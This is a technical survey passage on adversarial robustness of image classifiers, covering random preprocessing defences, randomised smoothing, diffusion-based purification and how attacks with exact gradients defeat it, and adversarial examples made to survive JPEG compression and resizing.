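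The paper works through a case where the input is a single number x. For one class, x comes from a bell curve centred on +1, and for the other, from one centred on −1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the best classifier checks whether x is positive. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation that the defender chooses. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to offset the shift, and a majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining randomness. The paper's formulas give these figures for a defence with a standard deviation of 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.5.

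| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when the defence is added, falls with retraining, and returns to its starting point with the vote. The defence looks even worse in the middle column, which shows robust accuracy in the usual sense. The random shift lowers this accuracy at once, and retraining and the vote only bring it back to where it was. The apparent gain in the last column arises because the noise makes the classifier fail on many inputs before any attack, and the correct answers that remain are on average harder for an attacker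 to change.

Experiments on Imagenette showed the same pattern. When the defence used up to six of BaRT's transformations, retraining raised accuracy on transformed pictures above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When the defence added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked before retraining but became much more effective afterwards.

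Gao and colleagues' proof covers only the one-dimensional problem, and they did not train the full version of BaRT because of the computation involved. Real networks also never become perfectly invariant. A network could in principle learn to ignore the transformation on ordinary pictures but not on adversarial ones, and Gao and colleagues suggest that future defences aim for this.

### Attackers who can only send queries

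In a plain-language summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues write that they know of no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers, but accept that it hinders black-box attackers.

Many black-box attacks compare the model's scores for two nearly identical images, x and x + μu, where u is a random direction and μ a small step. The difference shows whether that direction helps. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, point out that this relies on the score belonging to exactly the image submitted. If the defender adds fresh noise of size ν to each query, the attacker receives

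f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are two random draws that the attacker never learns. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show that the ratio ν/μ determines how well this works. If the model is roughly linear near the image, the noise in the difference is about √2 · ν/μ times the signal. In one of their settings, ν is 0.02 (five grey levels) and μ is 0.001 (a quarter of a level), so the noise is 28 times as large as the signal. Averaging would need 800 pairs of queries for each direction just to make them equal.

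The attacker can respond with a larger μ. At ν = μ = 0.01, NES, an attack that estimates gradients, almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But a larger μ also makes the gradient estimate less accurate. Raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

The next table gives failure rates for ImageNet with a limit of 10,000 queries and a budget of 12.75 grey levels. Qin and colleagues tuned μ and the number of averaged queries in the attacker's favour. Bandit is another attack that estimates gradients, and Square Attack is the random search in AutoAttack.

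| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | NES fails | Bandit fails | Square Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 74.90% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| With noise | 73.00% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 61.60% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 58.15% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

Noise alone lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by only two points and requires no retraining, but Square Attack still succeeds about nine times in ten.

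Averaging repeated queries, the black-box version of EOT, helps some attacks more than others. With a fixed total of 10,000 queries on ImageNet and a small fixed μ, querying each image ten times cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%. NES's failure rate rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because it could take fewer steps. When Qin and colleagues allowed ten times as many queries, NES's failure rate fell to 69.1%.

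Geometric transformations may work better than noise. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, gave Square Attack 100,000 queries against adversarially trained networks, with ten queries for each candidate image. On ImageNet, the network kept 9.8% accuracy without randomness, 18.1% with noise, 25.6% with small random rotations and 27.5% with random crops. For rotations and crops, the defence took a majority vote over several predictions. But in a CIFAR-10 test with a single prediction, cropping lowered robust accuracy from 36.1% to 26.4%. The attack tries thousands of images, and a single random prediction gives each one a chance to succeed by luck.

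All these figures describe attackers with a limited number of queries and no substitute model. Qin and colleagues left out transfer attacks, which don't need the target's scores. Gao and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to work out the preprocessing from the model's answers and then average over it on a private copy. Adding noise is an easy way for a service that can limit queries to hinder attacks, but it does not eliminate adversarial examples.

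### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove that an image has no adversarial examples within a certain distance. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, restate the guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. Suppose that the most common label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every perturbation with an l2 length up to

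r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

The proof works because moving the image a small distance moves the cloud of noisy copies with it, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. With only two labels, a shift of length d cannot lower the leading label's probability from p_A to below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), for any network. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

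If the noise has σ = 0.5 and the leading label wins 90% of the time, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower that label's share to no less than 75%. The share cannot fall to 50% until the perturbation reaches the guaranteed radius of 0.64. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, a perturbation of that length changes each value by 0.42 grey levels. In a file of whole numbers, it could change at most about 26,700 values, or 18%, by one level each. A guarantee for the usual l-infinity budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1, about ten times as large, because that is the length of a perturbation that changes every value by four levels.

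The program cannot compute p_A exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if it draws 1,000 copies and all receive the same label, the bound is only 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5.

The guarantee holds against any attack, even by someone who knows the whole procedure, so it does not depend on noisy gradients or secret draws. The protection comes from the averaged classifier, and the random draws only estimate that average. The guaranteed label may still be wrong, however, and the guarantee does not cover perturbations larger than the radius. Larger noise extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to classify.

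A related result covers classifiers that use one noisy copy of the image instead of a vote. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), Pinot, Meunier and colleagues prove that an attacker with an l2 budget of α can lower such a classifier's accuracy by at most 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1. For α = σ this is 38 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 they report a guaranteed accuracy of 45% at a budget of 0.5, with 82% accuracy on unaltered images. The guarantee applies to average accuracy, whereas smoothing can certify the label of an individual image.

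Fischer and colleagues extended smoothing from pixel noise to rotations and shifts by drawing random angles or distances instead. Rotating an image introduces error because the program has to interpolate between pixels and round the result. Turning a picture by ten degrees and then back does not recover the original, so a proof about the rotated picture does not automatically cover the original. Their method bounds this error and uses ordinary smoothing to make the classifier robust to it. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, they certified half of the test images against rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

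## Purification with diffusion models, 2022 to 2026

Random noise can drown out an adversarial perturbation, but it also makes a picture harder to classify. A diffusion model can remove this noise. It is a neural network that generates realistic pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used one to build a purifier called DiffPure and reported that it had higher robust accuracy than comparable adversarially trained networks. Published robust accuracy figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 now range from about 10% to 81%, depending mainly on how the attacker computes the gradient and how the evaluator counts a success.

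### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first mixes the input picture x with noise:

noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is noise from the standard normal distribution, and a is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the purifier adds more noise. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes through 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise levels, which makes a about 0.90 with the usual settings. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 41 grey levels, while an adversarial change of eight grey levels shrinks to 7.6.

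The purifier then goes back through the same 100 levels. At each one, the network N estimates the noise in the current picture xₜ, and the program computes

xₜ₋₁ = cₜ · ( xₜ − bₜ · N(xₜ, t) ) + σₜ · z

The numbers b, c and σ are fixed for each level, and z is fresh noise. Each step removes part of the estimated noise and adds a little new noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the final picture. The defender can use an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining either.

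Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial pictures closer to that of clean ones, but they do not prove how close the two get. Too much noise also destroys what the picture shows, so the defender has to compromise. At each pixel value the noise is about five times as large as the perturbation, but it is random and does not add up across values as a coordinated perturbation does. A change of eight levels at all 3,072 values has an l2 length of 443, or 420 after scaling, while the noise in that direction is typically only 41. The noisy picture still contains the perturbation, so the protection depends on how the denoiser treats it.

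### Why the attack is so expensive

A diffusion purifier presents attackers with most of the difficulties of earlier defences. It draws about 300,000 random numbers for each CIFAR-10 picture, so the attacker needs expectation over transformation (EOT). It runs a network 100 times in a row, so the gradient may vanish or explode, as people had expected with PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Backpropagation also needs the intermediate results of every run, so memory use grows with the number of runs. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against diffusion purifiers to these three problems.

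An attack with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step would run the denoiser 400,000 times for one image, not counting backpropagation. Most evaluations therefore use only 256 or 512 test images.

Attackers have three main ways to save memory:

- The adjoint method treats purification as the solution of a continuous equation and gets the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. It stores almost nothing, but numerical errors make the gradient inaccurate.
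- A surrogate process denoises in fewer, larger steps, for example 10 instead of 100. The attacker backpropagates through this shorter process and then tests the image on the full one.
- Checkpointing stores only the picture at each step. On the way back, the program reruns the denoiser one step at a time to recover the other results. The gradient is exact if each rerun matches the original.

### From 71% to 47%

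Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to compute gradients and ran AutoAttack with 20 random draws per step on 512 images. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable adversarially trained network without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure kept 40.93% to 44.39% accuracy, depending on the classifier.

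In one of their experiments, they removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness makes the defence stronger, but the same result would appear if randomness only made their attack weaker.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the same type of classifier and again used 512 images. Their version of PGD ran for 200 steps and averaged 20 draws at each step.

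| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Substitute for the purifier | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate process | 46.84% |

Changing only the gradient method lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. The surrogate gradient is an approximation, so these results did not show how far an exact gradient could lower accuracy. AutoAttack was less effective than plain PGD with the same kind of gradient, which is consistent with its poor results against other random defences. A separate re-evaluation in *ADBM* (2024) found an accuracy of 45.83%.

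Lee and Kim also attacked GDMP, a purifier that pulls the picture back towards the input during denoising. Its accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under their attack. Without this guidance, its accuracy was 38.44%, so the guidance, meant to preserve the picture's content, had also preserved the perturbation. Purification even harmed an adversarially trained network, whose robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% with a diffusion purifier in front of it.

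On ImageNet, DiffPure lost much less, falling from 40.93% to 38.71% with a ResNet-50, but there the attack ran for only 20 steps. Lee and Kim also proposed their own purifier, which repeats the process eight times with different amounts of noise and scored 42.15% in the same test. They chose its settings to do well against this attack and did not design a new attack for the purifier.

### Wrong gradients in the attack programs

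Checkpointing gives exact gradients in principle, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in every earlier implementation they examined. They wrote a replacement and checked its gradients against those of ordinary backpropagation.

One mistake involved rounding the time values. Many of these programs probably use a software library that converts the time into its own number format, which rounds slightly differently from ordinary arithmetic. If the checkpointing code uses ordinary arithmetic, it reruns the denoiser at slightly wrong times, and the differences build up. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image with 100 steps, the resulting error was as large as the correct gradient.

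Another mistake, in computing gradients through guided purifiers such as GDMP, was to treat the guide as a constant. The input affects the result both as the starting picture and as the guide. Suppose that 0.3 of an input value x survives the noise and denoising, and that guidance then moves the result halfway back to x. The output is (0.3x + x)/2 = 0.65x, so the true slope is 0.65, but a program that treats the guide as a constant gets 0.15. The guidance is often a gradient too, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which the usual software does not compute by default.

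The omission is worst for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. In the example, the first path would carry nothing of x, so the true slope would be 0.5 but the computed slope would be 0. The MimicDiffusion paper had reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients, used 128 draws per step, and cut this to 25.78%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

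The attack code that Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) used in *DiffHammer* contained a third error. It ran the purifier in small steps but backpropagated as if the steps had been twice as large, so the gradients did not match the purification that had been run.

Even correct gradient code gives a noisy estimate if it averages too few random draws. Earlier attacks mostly used 10 to 20. On one test picture, the gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64 draws, and Kassis and colleagues recommend at least that many when accuracy matters. Their main comparison used 10 to match earlier work and limit computation, so an attacker with more computing power might do better.

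When Kassis and colleagues purified each final image once, their attack used exact gradients to reduce DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% in only ten steps. An earlier study that also used checkpointing had reduced it to 62.11%. Lee and Kim had already reached a figure at least as low as 48% with an approximate gradient, although the classifiers may differ. Much of the further drop that Kassis and colleagues report comes from purifying each image more than once.

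### One pass, the worst of several, or a vote

DiffPure may classify the same image correctly on one pass and wrongly on the next. Early evaluations purified each finished adversarial image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can resubmit an image, and they counted an attack as successful if DiffPure misclassified the image on any of several passes. Kassis and colleagues added a majority vote, in which the defender purifies and classifies several copies of the image and returns the most common label.

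Suppose an attack produces three images that fool the defence in 10%, 30% and 60% of passes respectively. The next table compares the three scores for 11 passes, assuming every failed pass gives the same wrong label.

| Chance that a pass fails | Correct on one pass | Correct on all 11 | Correct by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 31% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 2% | 92% |
| 60% | 40% | Under 0.1% | 25% |
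| Average | 67% | 11% | 72% |

The attack and the defence are the same in every column, yet robust accuracy is 67%, 11% or 72%.

Real purifiers show a similar spread. Kassis and colleagues attacked two of them, paired with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps, using ten draws for each gradient and ten passes for each score.

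| Purifier | Gradient | Correct on all ten passes | Correct by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact | 7.03% | 16.8% |

With corrected gradients, the DiffHammer attack lowered DiffPure's worst-case accuracy to 10.16%, but under the vote it beat the standard attack by only about one percentage point, or three images.

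Worst-case scoring partly measures luck, because the program tested ten passes at every attack step and counted a picture as defeated after one failure. A picture could go through as many as 1,000 passes if none failed sooner. BPDA leaves 72% accuracy under the vote, so it seldom finds an image that fools the purifier reliably, yet it appears to defeat two thirds of the pictures when a single failure counts.

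The right score depends on how people use the system. A spam filter that lets senders retry without limit is close to the worst case. A service that blocks a user after one failed attempt is closer to a single pass, but the evaluator should still average over many passes, because one random result per picture is a noisy measurement. A vote over several passes suits a defender with enough computing power to run them. It also makes attacks easier to compare, since an image has to succeed on about half the passes.

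On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, an attack using exact gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 12.11% in the worst case and 29.69% under the vote. The test used eight passes and a WideResNet-50-2 classifier. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39% for the same type of classifier.

Kassis and colleagues also tried changes that spread smoothly over neighbouring pixels, which noise hides less well than fine patterns. This attack cut DiffPure's accuracy under the vote to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. It limits its changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of the largest change to a pixel value, so these figures can't be compared directly with the others.

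### Compression and randomness

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved adversarial images further from the originals, although it is meant to bring them closer. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average l2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. The largest change to any pixel value grew from 8 grey levels to about 81.

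Most of that movement comes from the purifier's own noise. When Yuezhang and Wei purified one picture repeatedly with different random numbers, the results lay on average 3.28 from their centre. When they fixed the random numbers and purified many slightly different pictures, the distance from the centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. For any one set of random numbers, the purifier moves the picture a long way but shrinks the differences between neighbouring pictures to about a quarter. An adversarial perturbation shrinks too, and may no longer be large enough to reach the decision boundary.

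In a test of how much this compression protects the classifier, the attacker used the same random numbers as the defence. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The second column is the average length of a small random change after purification, divided by its length before.

| Noise steps | Length that remains | Accuracy when the attacker knows the random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
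| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

Accuracy rose with stronger compression, and the relationship was nearly the same for two other denoising methods. With 100 steps and random numbers unknown to the attacker, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. Yuezhang and Wei attribute about 24 points of the PGD figure to compression and the other 48 to randomness, which they describe as gradient masking.

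That description is too strong for an attacker who cannot predict the random numbers. Such an attacker has to find one perturbation that works for most draws, which is harder than finding one for a known draw. The perturbations for two different draws had little in common, with a cosine similarity of only 0.08. Part of the gap still comes from the attack's weakness, since Lee and Kim brought a similar purifier's robust accuracy below 47% without knowing the random numbers. The 24% was measured with the defence's randomness removed, and the robust accuracy against an ordinary white-box attacker probably lies between the two figures.

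Adding randomness can raise a purifier's measured robustness by more than it improves actual protection. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) increased the share of fresh noise at each denoising step, and measured robustness against PGD with EOT rose steadily. But an attacker needs more random draws to estimate a noisier purifier's gradient equally well, so part of the rise may come from a weaker attack.

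### Why BPDA suits JPEG but not a diffusion purifier

BPDA with the identity assumes that a small change to the input produces roughly the same change in the output. This is mostly true of JPEG compression at ordinary quality settings. Rounding makes JPEG's exact gradient useless, but the decoded image stays close to the input, and changes large enough to survive the rounding pass through almost intact. Athalye and colleagues used only this approximation to reduce a JPEG defence's accuracy to 0% in 2018.

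The exact gradient of a diffusion purifier is informative but takes a great deal of computation. The identity is a poor substitute for it because the purifier shrinks some changes to the image far more than others. If it shrank every change to a quarter of its size, PGD would be unaffected, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Yuezhang and Wei find that the purifier largely preserves changes that lead to another natural-looking picture and suppresses the rest.

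Suppose an attacker can either shade a broad area or add a fine texture.

| Change | Classifier's gradient | Share that survives purification | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shading | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fine texture | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

BPDA uses only the classifier's gradient, so it gives more weight to the texture, which the purifier then removes. The exact gradient also accounts for the purifier and gives more weight to the shading, which is six times as effective. More steps or more draws would not help BPDA, because its average gradient points in the wrong direction.

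A shorter diffusion process makes a much better substitute. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed adversarial images on one such purifier and tested them unchanged on eight other defences. At 4/255, an average of 80.4% succeeded. Three of the eight were simple defences such as JPEG and blurring, and all eight used the same classifier, so the average does not measure diffusion purifiers alone. Still, the result suggests that keeping the choice of purifier secret gives little protection.

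### Purifiers based on learned compression

Some newer purifiers avoid both randomness and the long loop by using a learned compressor, in which one network reduces a picture to a short code and another rebuilds the picture from it. Designers can train the second network only to stay close to the original, or also to make the result look realistic. If the code has lost the texture of a tree's leaves, a compressor trained for realism generates plausible leaves.

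In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked several compressors in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Depending on the compressor, they used exact gradients, BPDA with the identity, or BPDA with a small network that imitated the compressor, and reported the result of the most effective attack. The table gives accuracy at 4/255.

| Compressor | Ordinary version | Realistic version |
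|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19% | – |
| Hyperprior and its realistic counterpart HiFiC | 0.98% | 11.83% |
| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% |
| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% |

Realism improved robustness in every pair compared. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic pictures are inherently harder to attack and that hidden gradients do not explain the difference. The realistic MRIC kept 21.10% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but only 6.40% at 16/255.

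These compressors are deterministic, so every pass gives the same label and the attacker needs no EOT. The attacker can also compute exact gradients for the learned ones. The weak point of the evaluation is that PGD ran for only 10 steps by default, far fewer than Carlini and colleagues had advised. For MRIC, Räber and colleagues tried only PGD with exact gradients. The ranking of the compressors may well hold under a longer attack, but the 39% is a loose upper bound.

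### The record of January 2026

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, added more noise instead. Their purifier corrects the picture during denoising to keep it from ending up so close to the input that the perturbation might survive, or so far away that the content changes. It uses a newer type of diffusion model that needs at most 38 steps. Purifying an ImageNet picture takes 1.08 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's purifier. They report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, about two points above the previous best result they cite.

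With so few steps, an attacker can backpropagate through the whole purifier without running into the memory problem or needing an adjoint method or a surrogate. Nguyen and colleagues state that their defence does not rely on obfuscated gradients, but they suspect that the extra noise helps by misleading white-box attacks that depend on the diffusion model's estimates. If so, an attacker needs more random draws than usual to get a reliable gradient, and exact backpropagation does not reduce that number.

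AutoAttack is also a doubtful basis for a record. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was almost 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD with EOT. DiffPure's 2022 ImageNet result, 44.39% under AutoAttack, was slightly higher than the new record, but it fell to 29.69% when Kassis and colleagues attacked with exact gradients and scored by a vote. A comparable test of NADD would use PGD with exact gradients, increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling, and score each image over many passes.

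## JPEG compression, resizing and screen capture, 2017 to 2026

Ordinary software alters pictures, usually to save space or fit a screen. A photo-sharing site may shrink and compress every upload, and a program that shows screenshots to a model often resizes them first. An adversarial image can survive these changes if the attacker combines expectation over transformation (EOT) with a substitute gradient for the rounding steps.

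Attackers also use EOT to make adversarial patches, printed patterns that make a classifier return a chosen label when they appear somewhere in a scene. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, credit Brown and colleagues with the first successful one. The attacker looks for the patch p that maximises

E[ P(yₜ | A(t(p), x)) ]

Here A pastes the transformed patch t(p) into a picture x. The average covers random pictures as well as random sizes, angles and positions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene. According to *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022), Eykholt and colleagues showed that graffiti on a stop sign could make a classifier misread it, both in simulations and in the real world.

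A perturbation hidden in a photograph has to be faint, so it is much more vulnerable to compression than patches or graffiti, which can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes.

### Where JPEG loses the gradient

JPEG compression and decompression take five steps:

1. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness value and two colour values per pixel. Brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.
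2. It usually averages the colour values over squares of two by two pixels, because people see less detail in colour than in brightness.
3. It cuts the picture into blocks of eight by eight values. The discrete cosine transform turns each block into 64 coefficients, which measure how strongly the block contains each of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine.
4. It divides each coefficient by a number from a fixed table and rounds the result to a whole number.
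5. The decoder multiplies by the same table and reverses the other steps.

The encoder also packs the whole numbers into a smaller file without losing information. The first three steps only compute weighted sums, so gradients pass through them easily. The rounding in step 4 blocks gradients, and so does the decoder's final rounding of pixel values.

JPEG's quality setting scales a table of divisors. At quality 50, the standard table for brightness divides the flat pattern by 16 and the finest by 99, so fine patterns are much more likely to round to zero. The divisors are half as large at quality 75 and twice as large at quality 25.

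Suppose an attack raises a coefficient from 32 to 37, and the coefficient's divisor at quality 50 is 24. A typical pixel in the 64-pixel block changes by only 0.6 grey levels.

| Quality | Divisor | 32 is decoded as | 37 is decoded as | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 12 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 50 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| 25 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

At quality 50, 32/24 = 1.33 rounds to 1 and 37/24 = 1.54 rounds to 2, so compression makes the change almost five times larger. At the other two settings, compression erases the change. An attack fitted to one quality setting can therefore fail at a higher quality as well as a lower one.

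### Smooth rounding or straight-through

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced rounding with a curve that has a usable slope:

smooth(x) = round(x) + (x − round(x))³

The curve never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope rises from zero at whole numbers to 0.75 at the halfway points, so the gradient gives more weight to coefficients that are close to rounding to a different whole number. However, the curve climbs by only 0.25 between halfway points and jumps by 0.75 at each one, and the gradient doesn't include those jumps.

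Another substitute, x − sin(2πx)/2π, has no jumps but can differ from true rounding by up to 0.5. *TAFIM* (2021), which protects photographs of faces from manipulation software, compared several substitutes and got its best results with this one. Using true rounding in the forward pass and this substitute's slope in the backward pass worked about as well.

The next table applies each method to the coefficient of 32 at quality 50.

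| Method | Value of 1.33 after rounding | Decoded coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rounding | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| Cubic curve | 1.04 | 24.9 | 0.33 |
| Sine curve | 1.20 | 28.7 | 1.50 |
| Straight-through estimator | 1 | 24 | 1 |

The straight-through estimator gives the network exactly what JPEG would produce, but its slope is 1 for every coefficient, whether or not the coefficient is close to rounding to a different value. In the backward pass, the division by 24 and the later multiplication by 24 cancel, as do the block transform and its inverse, and the two colour conversions. If the encoder skips the colour averaging, the backward pass through the whole of JPEG is therefore the identity, which Athalye and colleagues used against the JPEG defence in 2018. With colour averaging, the backward pass also averages the colour part of the gradient over each square of four pixels, so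 the gradient reflects the loss of fine colour patterns.

Sitawarin and colleagues instead used the cubic curve in both directions, but this approach works well only if the copy closely matches real JPEG. Reich (2023) measured how closely such copies match a standard encoder in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*. The figures below are his average results, converted to a typical error per pixel value in grey levels.

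| Copy of JPEG | Quality 1 to 10 | Quality 11 to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and Song's | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Reich's, smooth | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Reich's, straight-through | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Much of the difference at low quality comes from details other than rounding. For example, real encoders cap the divisors at 255, but Shin and Song's copy doesn't, so at quality 1 it would divide the coefficient in the example by 1,200. A coefficient of 300 would vanish, while a real encoder would keep it as 255. At the quality settings that websites normally use, the choice of copy probably matters much less.

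### Sampling the quality setting

Shin and Song tested their attack on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures and evaluated it with a real JPEG encoder. Every model first truncated its input to 8-bit values, so an attack could not succeed through changes smaller than one grey level. The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks with a budget of seven grey levels.

| Attack optimised for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
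|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four at once | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The images optimised for quality 25 almost never worked when left uncompressed. In a similar test with a budget of nine levels, images optimised for quality 75 succeeded 94.6% of the time at that setting and 6.0% at quality 50.

The attack on all four settings combines their gradients, giving more weight to settings with a lower loss. If two settings have losses of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. This weighting counteracts a problem with averaging the losses, which tends to concentrate the attack on cases where the classifier is already wrong. In the table, the combined attack beat the specialised one even at quality 25, although its perturbations were slightly longer. The combined attack was weaker in untargeted attacks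 with a budget of one grey level, where the model kept 27.9% accuracy at quality 25, compared with 12.9% under the specialised attack.

Shin and Song tested only the settings they had optimised for, and success at 25, 50 and 75 does not guarantee success at 60. With EOT, the attacker would draw a new quality setting at each step instead. For a file that a website will shrink and compress, the attacker maximises

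E[ ℓ( J( R( round(x′) ), q ) ) ]

where R resizes the picture, J compresses and decompresses it at a random quality q, and ℓ measures the attack's success. The inner rounding produces the whole-number file that the attacker can actually upload. As with attacks that round pixel values at every step, the program can keep an unrounded running total for each pixel and use the straight-through estimator for both kinds of rounding.

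Resizing is easier to handle because it mostly computes weighted averages. Halving a picture's width and height may replace each block of four pixels with their mean. Changes of +4, −4, +4 and −4 then cancel out, while four changes of +4 raise the mean by 4. Each original pixel receives a quarter of the resized pixel's gradient, so the gradient automatically favours broad patterns over fine ones.

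*Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) built a differentiable model of this combination, halving followed by JPEG, which it describes as routine on photo-sharing services. At quality 50, the model gave pictures about as good as those from a standard encoder at quality 80, so the same setting can give different image quality in different programs. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) goes further and trains a network that includes a differentiable JPEG layer to imitate a given platform's processing.

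### MetaCloak-JPEG

People can also use adversarial perturbations to protect their own pictures. DreamBooth, a method from 2023, uses only four to eight photographs of a person to train an image generator to depict that person. Protective perturbations are meant to spoil this training, but they have to survive when the site hosting the photographs compresses them.

JPEG compression weakens some protections more than others. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) found that every protection it tested lost some of its effect under compression, noise or scaling. But *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025), whose method tries to stop models from working out where a photograph was taken, reports almost no loss of protection when JPEG quality falls from 95 to 75, and little at 50.

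*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) optimises protective perturbations through JPEG with the straight-through estimator. It uses 200 steps of PGD with a budget of eight grey levels to raise the generator's denoising loss (its error in recovering a picture from added noise). Each step averages the gradients from four random transformations, which may include compression, blurring, flipping and cropping. The paper says about 70% of the samples include JPEG, but the probabilities it lists add up to 85%.

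The quality setting starts at 95. Its lower limit falls steadily to 50 over the first 100 steps, and the program then samples from the full range of 50 to 95. Fardin and colleagues start with mild compression because they expect heavy rounding to make the early gradients too noisy.

They compare their method with PhotoGuard, an earlier protection with the same budget. The table gives the denoising loss at five of the nine quality settings they tested. A higher loss should mean better protection.

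| Quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
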